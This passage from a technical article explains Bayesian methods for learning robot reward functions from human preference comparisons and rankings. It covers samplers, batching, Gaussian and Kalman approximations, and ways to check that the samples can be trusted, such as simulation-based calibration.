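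Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh argue that the adaptive Metropolis sampler would keep the one-at-a-time method slow even with ready-made queries. That may depend on the code, since a chain that takes milliseconds when compiled can take about a second as an ordinary Python loop. A designer facing long waits should time sampling and scoring separately before replacing the sampler. Scoring time is proportional to the number of candidate queries, so 50,000 take a tenth as long as 500,000.

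With neural-network rewards, sampling can take most of the time. Zhou and Biyik ran a chain over the last layer of a network for 60 queries per run. The reported runtime was 780 minutes when the robot chose queries by information gain and 572 minutes when it chose them at random, which requires no scoring. Scoring probably doesn't account for all of the 208-minute difference, because choosing by information gain added only about 2 minutes to their Kalman filter method with the same number of samples and the same pool of queries.

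### What batching costs in queries

Questions in a batch can't adapt to each other's answers, so they can yield less information than questions asked one at a time. If answers are perfect, ten questions asked one at a time can each halve the remaining possibilities, which gives 10 bits. If the robot fixes all ten in advance, each corresponds to a plane through the centre of the ball of weights. With four features, the planes cut the ball into at most 260 regions. The answers reveal only which region contains the true weights, so they give at most log₂ 260, or 8.0 bits. The limit is 4.3 bits with two features and 9.6 bits with six, so the minimum loss from batching is smaller when there are more features.

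A badly chosen batch loses much more. The divisive query from the earlier example, with answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, has a gain of 0.71 bits. A second copy of it adds only 0.17 bits, while a different query with probabilities of 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05 would add another 0.71 bits. The highest-scoring queries in a long list are often near-duplicates, so the robot also has to make the batch diverse.

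The best general method in the paper uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours sets of dissimilar items. It first keeps the 200 queries with the highest information gain. In its simplest form, it then scores a pair of queries with gains g₁ and g₂ as:

g₁² × g₂² × (1 − s²), where s = exp(−‖φ₁ − φ₂‖² / (2σ²))

Queries with identical feature differences have a similarity s of 1, so their score is zero. σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two queries with gains of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.9 score 0.046. Replacing one of them with a query that has a gain of 0.5 but a similarity of 0.2 to the other raises the score to 0.118. The algorithm extends this score to larger sets and adds one query at a time until the batch is full.

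In simulations with 100 reward functions per task, this method learned fastest in four of five tasks. In the lunar lander task, the best method was a simpler rule that repeatedly takes the two most similar queries and deletes the less informative one. Choosing the ten queries with the highest gains was the worst method overall.

Driving simulations with different batch sizes showed the expected trade-off between time per query and number of queries. The results appear only as learning curves, with no count of the extra queries. The comparison with one-at-a-time queries is less useful because the two methods search for queries differently. In the tossing and lunar lander tasks, the one-at-a-time method learned poorly because its optimiser failed to find good trajectories.

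Batching can save time even if it needs many more questions. If a person takes 10 seconds to watch and answer, each driving question takes about 46 seconds with the one-at-a-time method and 13 in a batch, so batching is faster unless it needs over 3.5 times as many questions. But people may lose patience before they finish the extra questions. In a study of the batch approach, ten people each answered 150 questions per task. About 70 were enough for sensible driving and 100 for reasonable tossing, far more than the 15 in the Fetch study. These batches used volume removal, so batching may not be the only reason for the high numbers. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, since the first questions are the most informative. Batches also let several people with similar preferences answer at the same time.

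### Running the chain while the person watches

The robot can avoid most of the wait without asking questions in batches, because its processor is idle while the person watches and decides. A hybrid of the two update methods uses that time:

1. After t answers, the robot shows the next query.
2. While the person watches, it runs a chain on the posterior for those t answers, starting from one of the previous samples.
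3. It reweights the new samples twice, once for each possible answer to the query on screen, and finds the best follow-up question in each case.
4. When the answer arrives, it keeps the matching importance weights and immediately shows the follow-up question it has prepared.
5. It returns to step 2, with the new answer included in the posterior.

The robot reweights each set of samples only once before replacing it, so degeneracy can't build up over the session. A single answer can still lower the weight ESS, but the fraction that remains, given earlier as mean(p)² / mean(p²), is at least mean(p), the probability that the robot predicted for that answer. This is because the answer's probability p is never above 1, so mean(p²) is never above mean(p). An answer with a predicted probability of 50% leaves at least half of the weight ESS, and one with 10% leaves at least a tenth. After a very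 surprising answer, the robot can resample and apply a few Metropolis moves before its next question.

With a ready-made list, preparing for both answers takes less than twice the work of preparing for one, because the products w · φ are the same in both cases and only the importance weights differ. With trajectory optimisation, the robot has to run two separate searches, preferably on separate processors. The computation must also fit into the viewing time. If a person takes 15 seconds, the 29 seconds that Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh needed for sampling and scoring would be too long, and the robot would need a shorter list or faster code. If an answer comes before the chain finishes, the robot can reweight the previous set for the last two answers, but the weight ESS will be lower.

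This schedule is an untested proposal. It relies on a short burn-in, which Zhou and Biyik used successfully in their last-layer chain. They ran 500 warm-up steps at the start of the session but only 20 after each new answer. They followed each warm-up with 500 more steps, so an update took 520 steps instead of 1,000.

### Several people or tasks

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) models people with different preferences by giving each person or task m its own reward weights wₘ and a share αₘ of the answers. The robot has to learn both without knowing which person or task each answer came from.

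Comparisons between two trajectories may not be enough to learn reward weights when the answers come from more than one person. Suppose two people have exactly opposite reward weights and each gives half of the answers. If the first picks trajectory A with probability P, the second picks it with probability 1 − P. The average is then 0.5 for every question, so no number of answers will reveal the weights.

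Rankings help because each one contains several choices by the same person. In the Plackett–Luce model, the person picks a favourite with probability proportional to exp(reward), then picks the next favourite from the remaining trajectories in the same way. For K trajectories ranked ξ₁ to ξ_K, the probability of the ranking is:

Σₘ αₘ × Πᵢ [exp(wₘ · Φ(ξᵢ)) / (exp(wₘ · Φ(ξᵢ)) + … + exp(wₘ · Φ(ξ_K)))]

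Suppose the first person gives three trajectories rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the second gives them −2, 0 and 2. Each person ranks the second trajectory in the middle with probability 0.77, compared with one third for someone ranking at random, so a few dozen rankings would show that the answers aren't random.

Myers and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem which guarantees that, apart from exceptional cases, unlimited rankings of K trajectories can identify M reward functions if M is at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!. The brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. The guarantee therefore covers two reward functions with rankings of six trajectories, and up to six with rankings of eight. Shorter rankings can still be informative, as the example shows, but they lack this guarantee. Longer rankings take more effort, since sorting six trajectories can require ten pairwise comparisons.

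The method uses Metropolis–Hastings to sample all the reward weights and shares together. Six trajectories have 720 possible rankings, so instead of summing over all the rankings, it estimates information gain by simulating one per sample. It then searches for the best query with simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse queries less often as it runs.

With two people, the posterior has the matching peaks described earlier, but a chain that stays on one of them still scores queries correctly, because both peaks predict the same rankings. Averaging over both peaks would wrongly give both people the same blend of preferences. If the posterior has other peaks that don't come from swapping the two people, the robot needs several chains with widely spread starting points, or particles that cover all the peaks.

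In simulations with 100 pairs of people and 15 rankings per pair, a model with a single reward function didn't improve with more rankings, while a model with two did. In a user study, 24 people ranked lunar lander trajectories after an instruction either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The robot wasn't given the instruction that applied to each ranking. Choosing queries by information gain took about 35% fewer rankings than choosing them at random to reach the same accuracy. In a second study, 13 pairs of people ranked ways for a Fetch robot to put a banana on one of three shelves, and choosing queries by information gain took about 10% fewer rankings.

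The designer must set the number of reward functions in advance, or fit models with different numbers and compare the results. A better sampler can't make up for a model with too few reward functions. When Zhou and Biyik trained single-reward networks on crowd-sourced human answers, none of their five methods predicted preferences well, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones. One of the five used a Markov chain, which doesn't assume the posterior has a single peak, so the likely problem is that the model had only one reward function for a mixed group of people.

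### Gaussian approximations

A Gaussian approximation to the posterior replaces the chain with a mean and a covariance matrix. The Laplace approximation puts the mean at the posterior's peak and sets the covariance to the inverse of the curvature there. The robot can then draw any number of independent samples without burn-in or thinning.

The Laplace approximation works best after many answers, but it can be reasonable after only a few. Suppose the reward has one unknown weight with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1/3, and a person gives the same answer to three questions with φ = 3. The Laplace approximation has a mean of 0.52 and gives the weight an 8.6% chance of being negative, while numerical integration gives 0.59 and 5.8%. The approximation underestimates the mean and overestimates the chance of a negative weight because the true posterior is skewed. The robot can correct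 this by importance sampling with the Gaussian as the proposal. Caution is still sensible, because when Merker and colleagues tested a Gaussian summary on its own, the learned rewards were worse than with the standard method.

Bıyık and colleagues model rewards with a Gaussian process, so the rewards don't have to be linear. In their example, a robot plays a form of mini-golf with eight targets. A linear reward might need a feature for the distance to each target, while a Gaussian process needs only the speed and angle of the shot. They use the Laplace approximation, which finds the posterior's peak and curvature and treats the posterior as another Gaussian process. Expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian to each answer's contribution in turn, is more accurate but slower.

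Sampling would be inconvenient here because the robot would have to sample a whole function and evaluate it at every candidate trajectory. With the Gaussian approximation, it can instead calculate information gain from the mean and covariance of the rewards of the two trajectories in a query. The covariance matrix has two rows per answer, or 400 rows after 200 answers. A computer can invert a matrix of that size in milliseconds, so the length of a human session rarely limits the method. However, the method assumes a small number of features.

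### Neural-network rewards

A neural network can learn its own features, but it has thousands of weights or more. One way to keep sampling practical is to train the whole network by gradient descent and run the Markov chain only over its last layer. If the other layers stay fixed, their outputs act as features and the reward is linear in the last layer's weights, so the logistic posterior has a single peak as before. However, the samples don't represent uncertainty about the features.

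Bayesian Reward Extrapolation was an early sampling method for large reward models. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) introduced it for Atari games, where it learned from screen images and preferences over demonstrations, without the game score. It could test each reward without solving a planning problem, and its players were competitive with those from a method that learned only a single best reward. Zhou and Biyik cite *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), by Daniel Brown and colleagues, as evidence that sampling the last layer balances accuracy against computation.

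In September 2026, Zhou and Biyik replaced the chain with an extended Kalman filter, which keeps a Gaussian estimate and updates it by treating the answer model as locally linear. Their network has two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. A full covariance matrix for just those weights would have almost 17 million entries, so the filter works with 200 numbers, z, instead:

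1. Train the network on eight answers by gradient descent and save its weights along the way.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the weights moved. These become the columns of a matrix A.
3. Write the network's weights as θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is the end point of the training, and start with a Gaussian distribution for z centred at zero.
4. After each answer, update the mean and covariance of z with the Kalman filter.
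5. Draw samples of z, convert them to networks and use them to score the next queries.

The two-weight driving example shows the update in step 4. To keep it simple, treat the answer as a single number, 1 for trajectory A and 0 for B. With a linear reward, z can be the reward weights themselves. Start with a mean of (0, 0) and a variance of 0.07 for each weight, and suppose the person picks A when φ = (3.5, −3.0). The predicted probability is P = 0.5, and its slope is H = P(1 − P)φ = (0.875, −0.75). With a noise variance V of 0.07, the filter calculates:

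- S = 0.07 × ‖H‖² + V = 0.093 + 0.070 = 0.163
- gain = 0.07 × H / S = (0.376, −0.322)
- new mean = gain × (1 − 0.5) = (0.188, −0.161)

The variance along φ falls from 0.070 to 0.030, and the predicted probability of A rises to 0.76. A Laplace approximation with the logistic answer model gives a variance of 0.052 and a probability of 0.63. The filter gives this answer too much weight because it uses a fixed noise variance of 0.07, whereas an answer with even odds has a variance of 0.25. It gives too little weight to answers it predicts with more than about 92% confidence. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings, so these need tuning before a real person uses the system.

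The paper tests the method with simulated answers on 12 control tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen and maze navigation. The method learned significantly faster than an ensemble of five networks, random dropout of network units, and a Laplace approximation. It performed about as well as the last-layer chain (p = 0.064) but took 12 minutes instead of 780. The paper gives that chain's length as over a thousand steps per update in the main text but 520 in the appendix, so a better-tuned sampler might narrow the gap.

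Choosing queries by information gain significantly improved results over random queries for the last-layer chain, but not for the filter (p = 0.077). The filter's fast updates are therefore a stronger reason to use it than any improvement in its queries. Robots also behaved similarly under all the reward-learning methods when the researchers trained policies on the learned rewards.

### Matching the method to the situation

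The number of reward parameters and the shape of the posterior rule out some methods. The choice among the rest depends on how long a wait is acceptable and how many queries there are.

| Situation | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward, up to about eight features, one person, tens of queries | Fresh adaptive Metropolis chain after every answer | Some delay after each answer |
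| The same, but the next question must appear at once | Chain while the person watches, then one reweighting | Sampling and scoring must fit into the viewing time |
| About 10 to 20 queries and four features, with very simple code | Reweighting of several thousand prior samples | Degeneracy in longer sessions |
| Long sessions or many simulated users on a graphics card | Resample-move | More complicated code, and every move uses all past answers |
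| Slow query generation, or several people answering in parallel | Diverse batches, small at first | More questions in total |
| A mixture of people or tasks with unlabelled answers | Rankings of six or more trajectories, with several chains | More effort per answer, and the number of reward functions must be set |
| Nonlinear reward with a few features | Gaussian process with a Laplace approximation | Less accurate when the posterior is skewed |
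| Neural-network reward, with plenty of computing time | Markov chain over the last layer | No uncertainty about the learned features |
| Neural-network reward, one person, fast updates | Kalman filter in a subspace | Sensitive noise settings and a single peak |

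## Testing whether the samples can be trusted

A robot with a faulty sampler still asks questions, takes answers and produces an estimate, so the fault is hard to notice in an ordinary session. Designers can find most of these faults before involving real people by running the software on simulated answers. A sensible order is to test the whole learning loop, compare the sampler with a slower and more reliable one, check that the first sampler's uncertainty estimates are right, and then check the number of samples.

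### Simulated users with known reward weights

The designer draws about 100 weight vectors from the prior, simulates a person with each one and lets the robot learn from their answers. After every answer, the software records three measures:

- Alignment is the cosine between the true and estimated weights, w · ŵ / (‖w‖ ‖ŵ‖). It shows whether the robot has found the right direction.
- Held-out log-likelihood shows how well the posterior predicts answers to randomly chosen questions that the robot did not learn from.
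- Relative reward is the true reward of the trajectory that the robot finally chooses, divided by the true reward of the best one. It shows whether the robot behaves well.

Sadigh calculates alignment by averaging the cosine over the samples, whereas *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* takes the cosine of the average weights. If half of the samples point 30 degrees to one side of the truth and half point 30 degrees to the other, the first method gives 0.87 and the second gives 1. The second method can therefore give a high alignment even when the spread of the samples is far too wide or too narrow.

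Correlated features can make alignment low even when the sampler is working correctly. Suppose two features have the same value in every available trajectory, and the true weights are 0.8 and 0. Any pair of weights that adds up to 0.8 predicts the same answers. A perfect sampler spreads its samples along that line, and their average is (0.4, 0.4), which has an alignment of 0.71 with the true weights. More questions can't raise the alignment, but the robot still ranks every trajectory correctly.

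Different weights can also lead to the same best trajectory. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, simulated a ten-feature driving task in which people answered with a slider. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, alignment was only 0.86, but relative reward had reached 1. The robot chose from just 200 trajectories, which made it easier to pick the best one.

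High alignment doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives an example of a robot that trades path length against jerky movement. The true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and two estimates, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both have an alignment of 0.98. In one setting, the first estimate produces a path 1% worse than the best path under the true weights, and the second produces one 9% worse. With a different goal location, the first estimate's path is 5% worse and the second's is the best path.

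They also prove that the loss of reward has no upper limit at any alignment below 1. This holds only if the features can differ without limit. Let φ be the feature difference between the truly best trajectory and the one that the robot chooses. The robot chose its trajectory because ŵ · φ ≤ 0, so the loss w · φ is at most (w − ŵ) · φ. For weight vectors of length 1, this gives:

loss ≤ ‖φ‖ × √(2 × (1 − alignment))

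An alignment of 0.98 therefore limits the loss to 0.2‖φ‖. If the task's features are bounded, the loss is too, though it may still be too large.

In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's driving simulations, the correlation between alignment and relative reward averaged 0.45 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.96 across users and scenarios. The estimates were random weight vectors, not learned ones, so the correlation could differ late in a session. Relative reward applies only to the scenario where it is measured. Its correlation between one driving scenario and others averaged 0.48, so it makes sense to test each estimate in several scenarios, including some that the robot never used for questions. When rewards can be negative, the difference between the two rewards is easier to interpret than their ratio.

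A low relative reward may come from a poor planner instead of poor weights. Ellis and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing reward functions directly. One of their measures turns two reward functions into probabilities over a fixed set of test trajectories, then calculates the distance between the two sets.

Held-out log-likelihood doesn't require the true weights, so it also works with real people. For answers q₁, …, q_K, Wilde and colleagues average over the samples before taking the logarithm:

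log [(1/M) × Σᵢ P(q₁ | Q₁, wᵢ) × … × P(q_K | Q_K, wᵢ)]

The formula multiplies the answers' probabilities within each sample before averaging across samples, and this order affects the score. Suppose one sample gives each of two answers a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.1. The formula gives log 0.41. Averaging each answer's probability across samples before multiplying would give log 0.25, because it leaves out the information the first answer gives about the second. The score also depends on how noisy the answers are, so it can be used to rank methods on the same answers but has little meaning alone.

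The simulated people should at first answer according to the model the robot assumes. The batch experiments used simulated people who never made mistakes, although the robot expected some. This reduces random variation between runs but doesn't test the sampler on contradictory answers. Ellis and colleagues set the noise so that about 95% of answers agreed with the true reward. For a later stress test, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) provides two settings adapted from an earlier benchmark. The milder setting flips 10% of answers and discards 10%, while the harsher flips 20% and discards 25%. Both also simulate short-sighted people and people who judge similar options to be equal.

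### A long reference chain for the same answers

Learning curves mix the effects of the sampler with those of the questions. To isolate the sampler, the designer saves the questions and answers from a few simulated sessions and runs both the fast sampler and a very long reference chain on them. Both need the same data because, if each sampler were used to choose its own questions, the answers would soon differ and the two would be sampling from different posteriors.

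The reference might run for a million steps from widely spread starting points, with the designer using R-hat and chain ESS to confirm that the chains agree. For a task with four features, the designer can instead evaluate the posterior once on the grid of 6.25 million points described earlier. The grid takes longer to set up, but it uses none of the sampling code from the method under test, so the two are unlikely to share a mistake.

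The comparison covers means, covariances and query rankings, after perhaps 1, 5, 10 and 20 answers.

The difference between the means is most useful when divided by the reference standard deviation. With 1,000 independent samples, chance alone typically produces a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. In the earlier one-weight example, the Laplace approximation gave a mean of 0.52 instead of 0.59, an error of nearly 0.2 standard deviations that more samples would not remove.

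With 1,000 independent samples, estimated variances should be within about 10% of the reference. Comparing them along the reference posterior's widest and narrowest directions, as well as for each weight, is useful because a sampler can get every weight's variance right and still miss the correlation between two weights, which changes the predicted answers.

To compare rankings, the software scores the same 1,000 candidate queries with the fast sampler's samples and with the reference samples. It then takes the query that scores highest with the fast sampler's samples and looks up its reference score. If that query has a reference gain of 0.49 bits and the highest reference gain is 0.50, the disagreement is harmless, even if the two rankings differ a lot.

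This test shows the size and direction of an error. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that convergence diagnostics show neither, and that R-hat can miss a bias entirely when the posterior has an awkward shape. Errors that appear only after many answers suggest degeneracy or an unsuitable step size, while errors after a single answer suggest a mistake in the code.

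### Simulation-based calibration

A reference chain can check only a few sessions, and it may use the same faulty likelihood function as the fast sampler. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a test that needs no reference:

1. Draw true weights w from the prior.
2. Simulate answers to a series of questions from those weights.
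3. Draw L nearly independent samples from the posterior for those answers.
4. Choose a quantity, such as the weight on closeness to other cars, and count how many samples have a lower value than the truth. This count is the rank.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the software is correct, the truth is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to L among the L samples, because the true weights and the samples are all draws from the same posterior, given the answers.

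Suppose the true weight on closeness is −0.42 and nine posterior samples, sorted, are −0.81, −0.66, −0.58, −0.51, −0.47, −0.39, −0.30, −0.22 and −0.05. Five are below the true weight, so its rank is 5. Over 200 runs, each of the ten possible ranks should appear about 20 times, and a count between 10 and 32 is within the usual 99% range. The table shows the expected counts for several faults, assuming a bell-shaped posterior.

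| Sampler | Rank 0 | Rank 4 or 5 | Rank 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Samples spread half as widely as they should | 48 | 21 | 48 |
| Samples spread twice as widely as they should | 5 | 65 | 5 |
| Samples half a standard deviation too high | 40 | 36 | 9 |
| Samples from the prior, with all answers ignored | 20 | 40 | 20 |

If the samples are spread too narrowly, the rank histogram is U-shaped. If they are spread too widely, it has a hump in the middle, and if they are biased, it slopes. Correlated samples also make the ranks pile up at both ends, so Talts and colleagues thin the chain according to its effective sample size before ranking. With weighted particles, the software must first draw the nine samples in proportion to the importance weights. If the set has collapsed onto one particle, all nine samples are copies of it and the rank is always 0 or 9.

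The last row of the table shows a serious gap, because software that ignores every answer passes. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) closes it by also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, the log-likelihood of all the answers. The true weights usually fit their own answers better than random weights do, so if the software ignores the answers and samples from the prior, the log-likelihood of the true weights ranks near the top far too often. In the paper's Gaussian example, this check exposed the fault after a handful of simulations. It was also the first to reveal samples with the right spread for each parameter but the wrong correlation.

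A smaller bug is harder to catch. When Modrák and colleagues' software ignored one data point out of 20, the discrepancy in the total log-likelihood was small even after 1,000 simulations. The bug showed up relatively quickly in the log-likelihood of the missing point alone. An off-by-one error in a robot's code would most likely drop the first or the latest answer, so it makes sense to plot a separate histogram for the log-likelihood of each.

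The test takes little time for linear rewards. Two hundred runs of the 12,000-step chain with 20 answers need 192 million multiplications, which take about a second in compiled code. The robot can choose the questions actively in step 2, as it would with a real person. The simulated answers must follow the model that the sampler assumes. If the answers are logistic but the sampler uses Sadigh's surrogate, the ranks can be uneven even if the chain is perfect. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) creates such a mismatch on purpose and uses the resulting histograms to compare how well different models cope with data that break their assumptions.

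Many runs are necessary because a single recovered truth proves little. In an example from Talts and colleagues, the true value is 0, the prior and the noise both have a variance of 1, and the observation happens to be 2.1. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the truth looks rather unlikely. Code that wrongly sets both variances to 10 gives the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.2, and seems to recover the truth better. (The paper prints the variances, 0.5 and 5, as standard deviations.)

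Averaging over the whole prior can also hide a fault that affects only some kinds of people, or two faults that cancel out. Säilynoja and colleagues therefore start from the posterior of a particular session. They draw "true" weights from it, simulate further answers, fit the model to the old and new answers together, and rank the "true" weights as before. For a robot, a natural choice is a session with a very consistent simulated person, where the posterior is concentrated near the surface of the unit ball.

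### Doubling the number of samples

Even a correct sampler can supply too few samples to choose good queries. To check whether M samples are enough, the designer has the robot choose a query with M samples, then again with 2M new ones. If the two queries differ, the software scores both on a large independent set, such as the reference chain's samples, because each original set tends to overestimate the score of the query it was used to choose.

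Suppose the robot picks query 212 with 500 samples and query 87 with 1,000. If the queries' independent scores are 0.51 and 0.52 bits, the difference doesn't matter and 500 samples are enough. If the scores are 0.38 and 0.52 bits, using only 500 samples loses 27% of the available information. One comparison could look good by chance, so the designer should repeat it for perhaps 50 different histories of answers, including long ones.

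This test does not detect bias. A chain that redraws every step until it lands inside the ball samples from the wrong distribution, but its samples will lead to much the same queries whether M or 2M are used.

### When the answer model is wrong

All these tests use simulated answers, so they can't show whether real people behave as the model assumes. Talts et al. and Modrák et al. both stress this limit. With real people, there are also no true weights to compare the samples against. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) states that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true utility, and calls blind trust in such rewards unacceptable for safety-critical uses.

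A narrow posterior is not evidence that the model is right. Under the logistic model, every answer adds curvature to the log posterior, whichever trajectory the person picks. Random answers therefore also produce a narrow posterior, centred near w = 0. If the software rescales the average of the samples to length 1, as APReL does, the result looks like a normal set of preferences.

Held-out answers reveal this kind of error. Suppose the robot predicts 20 of them with 90% confidence each, and the person gives the predicted answer 14 times instead of the expected 18. If the 90% probabilities were correct and the answers independent, 14 or fewer matches would happen about 1% of the time. The average log-likelihood is −0.76 per answer, worse than the −0.69 from assigning every answer a 50% probability, even though the robot was right 70% of the time. Reducing the rationality coefficient β until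 the robot's confidence drops to 70% raises the average to −0.61.

A lower β can score better because the person is inconsistent, but they may instead be following a preference that the features don't record, which the robot's model treats as noise. Repeating questions helps to distinguish these cases. Someone who picks their usual answer 70% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while someone who always overtakes on the left, for reasons the features omit, gives the same answer nearly every time.

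People may remember their earlier answers, so repeated questions should come several questions later, with the two trajectories in swapped positions. Even then, frequent disagreement is stronger evidence than frequent agreement. A more direct test for missing features is to show pairs that look different but have equal features, for which the model predicts a 50% chance of each answer. If one trajectory passes on the left and the other on the right in each of ten such pairs, the probability under the model that the person picks the same side every time is 1 in 512.

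An unexpectedly high noise estimate is another warning. Wilde and colleagues simulated answers on a slider from −1 to 1 with a noise level of 0.1, but after pilot trials they used 0.35 for real people. They concluded that their model of how people use the slider might be inaccurate.

### Symptoms and next checks

The same symptom can have several causes, some of them harmless. Near-zero gain, for example, can mean that the robot has finished learning, its particles have collapsed, or the candidate queries are unsuitable. When Merker and colleagues' robot tells people to focus on certain features, its answer model ignores the rest, so comparing two trajectories that agree on the chosen features provides no information.

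| Symptom | Likely causes | Next checks |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment stops rising early | Correlated features, a failed search for trajectories, or degeneracy | See whether relative reward is still rising; try a ready-made query list; check the weight ESS |
| The robot keeps asking almost the same question | Collapsed particles, volume removal favouring identical trajectories, or near-duplicates in the list | Count the distinct particles; score a pair of identical trajectories; remove questions already asked |
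| Estimated gain is near zero for every question | One dominant particle, features on too small a scale, unsuitable candidates, or completed learning | Rescore the list with reference samples; look at the range of each feature difference |
| Runs with different random seeds disagree | Too few samples, a slow chain, several peaks, or queries of nearly equal value | Replay identical answers with each seed; double M; compare the chosen queries on reference samples |
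| The rank histogram is U-shaped | Samples that are too narrow or still correlated | Thin more heavily; compare covariances with the reference chain |
| Calibration passes but held-out predictions are overconfident | Inconsistent answers, missing features, or β set too high | Repeat questions; show different-looking pairs with equal features; refit β |
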